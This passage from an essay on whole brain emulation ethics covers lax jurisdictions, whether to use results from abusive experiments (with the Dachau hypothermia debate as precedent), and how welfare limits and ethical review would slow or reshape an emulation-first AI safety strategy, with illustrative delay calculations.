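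His alternative relies on self-interest. Emulations could pay agencies to protect them and leave any agency that served them badly. Agencies would look for mistreated emulations because each would be a potential customer. Countries could compete in the same way, by offering emulations citizenship and good laws in return for taxes.

Competition of this kind helps whoever does the choosing. It would suit an emulation with a job and savings, but a variant in a trial has neither, and an edit may leave it unable to sign a contract. The trustee could solve part of this problem by paying an agency before the laboratory starts the copy. But the laboratory has the first choice of country because it decides where to run the copy, so governments that want its investment would have a reason to weaken their rules. Chomanski admits that jurisdictions might narrow their definitions of abuse to attract research,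 in a "race to the bottom", and says he is not sure how to solve this.

Ship inspections suggest a partial way to restrain developers who work in countries with lax rules. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, and many choose one with low costs and light regulation. Since 1982, European ports have cooperated to inspect foreign ships regardless of flag, and they can detain unsafe ones. Countries could similarly refuse to admit any emulation or edit unless inspectors had checked how its developer had tested it, wherever the testing took place. This would give competing agencies a common minimum to build on, but it would work only if the developer wanted to sell to those countries.

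### Using results obtained by abuse

If an abusive laboratory found a safe edit, careful researchers would have to decide whether to use it. Doctors have argued about a similar question since the Second World War. In 1942 and 1943 at Dachau, the SS doctor Sigmund Rascher and others put about 300 prisoners in ice water to study how to revive German airmen who had come down in the sea. Between 80 and 90 died. Leo Alexander, who later advised the Nuremberg prosecutors, described the results in a 1945 report for the Allies, and hypothermia researchers cited the results for decades.

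In 1988 Robert Pozos, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, wanted to republish the data from the Dachau hypothermia experiments, because no ethical experiment could cool people so far. Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, said he would not print it. Supporters of using the data argued that it could save lives and that ignoring it would not help the dead. Opponents thought that citing it would make the experiments seem respectable and might encourage others. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger examined the records and found that the methods were poor, the accounts contradicted one another, and Sigmund Rascher, who ran the experiments, had a history of fraud. He concluded that the data was scientifically worthless, which made the moral question less pressing.

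Berger's objection would often apply to experiments on emulations too. A developer that hides its trials and selects for variants that do not complain will probably misjudge its edits. But some results are easy to check in software, since a careful laboratory could test a published edit on a partial model.

The concern that using unethically obtained results encourages abuse is stronger for emulations than it was for the Dachau data. The regime behind the Dachau experiments was long gone by 1988, but a laboratory that sold a successful edit could spend the money on further trials. Careful developers should therefore not use an edit while the laboratory that found it is still operating or stands to profit. They should also not make any arrangement with the laboratory in advance, since they would be paying for ethics dumping. If the damaged variants still exist in an archive, anyone who later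 benefits from the edit should help pay for their repair and upkeep.

Warnings of harm are different, because using them can spare people who have not yet been harmed and benefits the abuser very little. Suppose an abusive laboratory had tried the 13 memory edits from the worked example and reported that 11 of them caused damage. A careful laboratory that refused to read the report might repeat the trials and damage 11 more variants. A laboratory that uses the warning should say publicly where it came from and report the abusive laboratory to anyone who could stop it.

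## How these limits would slow or distort an emulation-first strategy

Keeping to these limits would slow a developer down, and an emulation-first strategy works only if emulations arrive before other advanced AI. The length of the delay depends on how fast emulations run, and it matters only if emulations have a realistic chance of arriving first.

### The case for emulations first

Salamon sets out the strategy in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Salamon thinks a powerful AI with almost any goals would change the world in ways that kill us, and that designing one with suitable goals is very hard. A copy of a particular person is more predictable, because it starts out with human values.

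The talk also argues that running emulations fast could give researchers more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leading emulation developer had a similar lead and ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, its emulated researchers would have about 4,000 subjective years for safety work. They would not stay ahead forever, since they would eventually design AGI themselves, but they could do it more carefully. Salamon concedes that moral objections might prevent some of this work, including repeated tests of one person from the same saved state.

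*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how a developer could improve emulations by teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. The developer could test changes that mimic drugs, brain surgery or different genes in the same way. Shulman calls the ability to delete failed experiments "essential" to this work, though he is describing what competition would reward, not recommending it. Limits on deletion would therefore restrict the part of the strategy meant to produce better emulations.

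Others have argued for an early start on different grounds. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a more recent plan, which its organiser calls "huge if true". However, Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if emulations come first, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and one to AI, so the first is worth the risk only if it makes the second much safer.

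### Doubts about the strategy

Salamon is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three would also help people build AI modelled on the brain.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this objection, arguing that a project would learn to emulate parts of the brain long before it could emulate a person. AI companies could copy those parts and train them into a powerful system that lacks human values. Solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would therefore do harm, and most projects that made progress would stop in that range. A reader's comment on the post answers that some of the work could be beneficial, particularly mapping the connections of whole brains. The post partly allows for this, since such a map need not reveal how a brain learns.

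Some critics also doubt that an emulated person would be easier to trust than an AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that researchers can inspect the inner states of language models and will have spent far more effort aligning and testing them than emulations. Even a perfect emulation of a decent person might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances of being emulated. Enhancement adds to this risk, because small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much cleverer would be a far larger change. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

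Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, began his research mainly because he hoped that emulations would reduce the risks of AI. He now says he is "less certain" that they will, given how fast AI is developing, and puts more weight on what they could do for neuroscience and medicine.

### How much time the limits would cost

Suppose that a laboratory improves its emulations in rounds. In each round, variants with new edits live for *s* subjective days at *v* times human speed, and a committee then takes *r* days to review the results and approve the next round. The time for *N* rounds is

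*N*(*s*/*v* + *r*).

The table uses invented figures of 50 rounds, 30 subjective days for each run and two weeks for each review.

| Speed of the emulations | Running time | Review time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of human speed | 411 years | 1.9 years | 413 years |
| Human speed | 4.1 years | 1.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 5 times human speed | 10 months | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 times human speed | 1.5 days | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

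Reviews take longer than the runs once the emulations are more than about twice as fast as humans. At 1,000 times human speed, reviews account for 700 of the 701.5 days. At a hundredth of human speed, a single run takes about eight years, and abolishing the review committee would save less than half a percent of the time.

Ethical review accounts for only part of the 700 days, because the staff would need time to analyse each round and design the next anyway. If a week of that work overlapped with each review, the committee would add only 350 days. It could also approve five rounds at a time, which would cut the total review time to 140 days, but it would then approve the later rounds before seeing the results of the earlier ones. Emulated reviewers working at 1,000 times human speed could finish a two-week review in about 20 minutes, provided that someone other than the laboratory ran them.

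The welfare safeguards could delay the programme more than the committee would. Under the withdrawal procedure for the memory trials, staff run each variant at normal speed for its first month, so a 30-day run would take 30 days. The 50 rounds would then take six years, even if the hardware could run the variants a thousand times faster. If staff also waited for one variant to finish before starting the others, each round would take 74 days and the programme about ten years.

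The committee alone would use up 1.9 years of Salamon's four-year lead, leaving the emulated researchers about 2,100 subjective years. Running the variants at normal speed would use up more than the whole lead.

The figure of 1,000 times human speed is doubtful, though. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the state of one emulated brain would fill the memory of about 20,000 high-end graphics processors. The processors would have to update their neurons and exchange signals for every 100 microseconds of the brain's time, and at ten times normal speed they would have only 10 microseconds to do it. Updating the neurons alone takes about 11, so ten times normal speed is out of reach, and the post puts the limit at roughly five times. The estimates were made with help from an AI model, and better chips would change them, but they would have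 to be wrong by a factor of 200 to allow 1,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, a four-year lead is only 20 subjective years, and 50 reviewed rounds would leave about six of those years.

The shortage of processors would also push a laboratory towards gentler trials. The post cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such processors by the end of 2026. The large memory trial has 2,000 variants that need 20,000 processors each, so it would occupy all of them for a month. A laboratory with 1% of the world's processors could run 20 variants at a time, and the large trial would take it more than eight years at normal speed. The staged version, which drops most edits after a day, would take about three months.

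With slow emulations, a developer would be more tempted to shorten the runs than to skip committee review. At a hundredth of human speed, cutting a run from 30 simulated days to three would reduce the wait from 3,000 days to 300, but the shorter run would miss any harm that takes a simulated week to appear.

### How the limits could distort the programme

A cautious committee would prefer tests on partial models and mice, which reveal much more about memory edits than about edits to character. It would therefore approve memory edits sooner, and after 50 rounds the programme might have cleverer emulations that were no more trustworthy than the original person. That would be a poor result for a strategy whose purpose is trust. If the critics are right about partial emulations, the laboratory would also be improving the models that AI companies could most easily use.

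Welfare checks could favour variants that rarely complain. As an invented example, suppose one in ten lines of variants is unusually docile, and staff continue a line only if its variants say they are content after each round. If docile variants say so 95% of the time and the others 70%, about 70% of the lines that survive ten rounds will be docile. Emulations that stay content whatever people do to them might also obey anyone who later controls them.

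The need for consent would affect who volunteers. A laboratory that must ask before deleting a copy would find it easiest to work with people who think deletion is like forgetting a day. Such people are not rare. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He also explains why giving such people power could be dangerous. He imagines two countries, each able to destroy the other at the cost of losing 90% of its own inhabitants in retaliation. For ordinary people that would be a disaster, but a population of copies that accept deletion could treat the loss as routine and rebuild itself.

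Guaranteeing every copy's upkeep would reduce this bias, because people who fear deletion could then volunteer too.

Fear of protests, lawsuits and the theft of scans could make developers secretive. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open methods and open-source software if the computers running emulations can be kept secure. A laboratory could publish its software, trial plans and failures while keeping the scans locked away. But if it expected every published failure to bring a lawsuit, it would probably publish nothing, and other laboratories would repeat the same harmful edits.

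Finally, developers might run more unedited copies instead of editing emulations. Karnofsky suggests in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that an emulated person could copy herself hundreds of times to try different ways of solving a problem or learning a skill, and keep only the most successful version. Shulman describes how staff could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it finishes. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

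Both methods avoid damaging anyone's brain, but they create huge numbers of short-lived copies. Karnofsky would let temporary copies retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. That may save less than he expects, because if memory determines how many processors an emulation needs, a slowed copy would still need nearly all of them unless engineers could keep most of its state in cheaper storage. Unedited copies would also share one person's blind spots, so a hundred of them would do more work than one but wouldn't necessarily show better judgment.

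### How the limits could help

Some of the time spent on review would improve the results. Each round builds on the last, so a harmful edit that the staff accept early remains in later rounds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each round has a 2% chance of adding a hidden harm, and that careful review lowers this to 0.5%. After 50 rounds, the chance that the emulation has no hidden harm is 36% (0.98⁵⁰) without careful review and 78% (0.995⁵⁰) with it.

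If the staff discovered these harms only at the end and had to start again, they would need an average of 2.7 attempts without review and 1.3 with it. At human speed, the programme would take about 11 years without review and under eight with it. At 1,000 times human speed, a laboratory without review could make all its attempts in four days and finish first, but it would keep that advantage only if its final inspection caught every hidden harm. If the inspection missed them, nearly two in three programmes without review would produce a damaged emulation, compared with about one in five with review.

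The limits could also make docility less common. Shulman expects copies that accept deletion to be more productive, which would give a developer free of the limits strong reasons to select for docility. Oesterheld expects competition among emulations to favour those that willingly create short-lived copies and consider a life with little leisure good. If emulations had a right to refuse and received upkeep whatever they answered, less obedient ones would be able to survive. Whether that outweighs the selection caused by welfare checks would depend on how well outside judges could tell contentment from submission.

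Good treatment also matters because the strategy's advocates want emulations for their concern for human beings, and an emulation that learned how a laboratory had deceived and deleted its copies would have reason to care less. Shulman concludes that humanity might do best to shape early emulations in benevolent directions through careful selection, testing and cultivation. That approach is closer to a slow programme of consenting volunteers than to the mass experiments he describes.

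### Whether emulations could still come first

Forecasts make the delay seem less important, because emulation will probably arrive late even without these limits. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) drew random values for the computing power an emulation would need, the money available, the price of computing and the progress of scanning and neuroscience. In each of 100,000 scenarios, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. If emulation is feasible at all, the model gave a 50% chance of it before 2064 and a 2.4% chance before 2040. Using a different set of data on computing prices raised the chance before 2040 to 10%. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses.

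The speed of the first emulations would also depend partly on which requirement was met last. In the model, hardware came last in 56% of the scenarios. A laboratory could then barely afford one emulation and might have to run it slowly. Neuroscience came last in 35%. By then computing could be cheap enough to run many emulations, or very fast ones, and human review would take up most of the research time.

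Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says he could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will speed the work up much, because it depends on chemistry and on handling real tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would have no single original, so staff could not rely on that person's consent or memories, or check the emulation's character against a known person's. Copying someone people already trust would have to wait for a later advance.

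AGI is likely to arrive much sooner than emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and finds "essentially no overlap" between the forecasts for AGI and those for emulation. Even if AGI took until 2050, Sandberg's model would give emulation only about a one in four chance of coming first, and the trials would still take years after that.

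Once built, a strong AI could help to build emulations. The post estimates that learning how neurons change over time would take three to 12 months, checking the method on mice two to four, and scanning a human brain another two to four, for a total of seven to 20 months, because most of the steps have to happen in order. By then, though, AI systems would be cheaper and easier to improve than emulated people. The strategy would work only if governments halted the development of more advanced AI until laboratories had built and tested emulations. The post estimates about a 1% chance that such a moratorium holds and emulations would be useful.

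In that world, the effect of ethical review depends on how long the moratorium is likely to last. Suppose that building the first emulation takes 12 months and that 50 rounds of trials at five times human speed take 10 months without review or 33 with it. The moratorium must then last 22 months without review or 45 with it. If its chance of collapsing is the same every month and it lasts one year on average, the chance that it lasts long enough is 16% without review and 2% with it. If it lasts 20 years on average, the chances are 91% and 83%. Review lowers the chance most when the average is a little under three years, from about 50% to 25%.

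So review could set the strategy back considerably if everyone expected a moratorium to last only two or three years. A developer that wanted to cut corners on review would have to show that governments could hold the moratorium for 22 months but probably not for 45, and explain why extending it was harder than doing without the committee.
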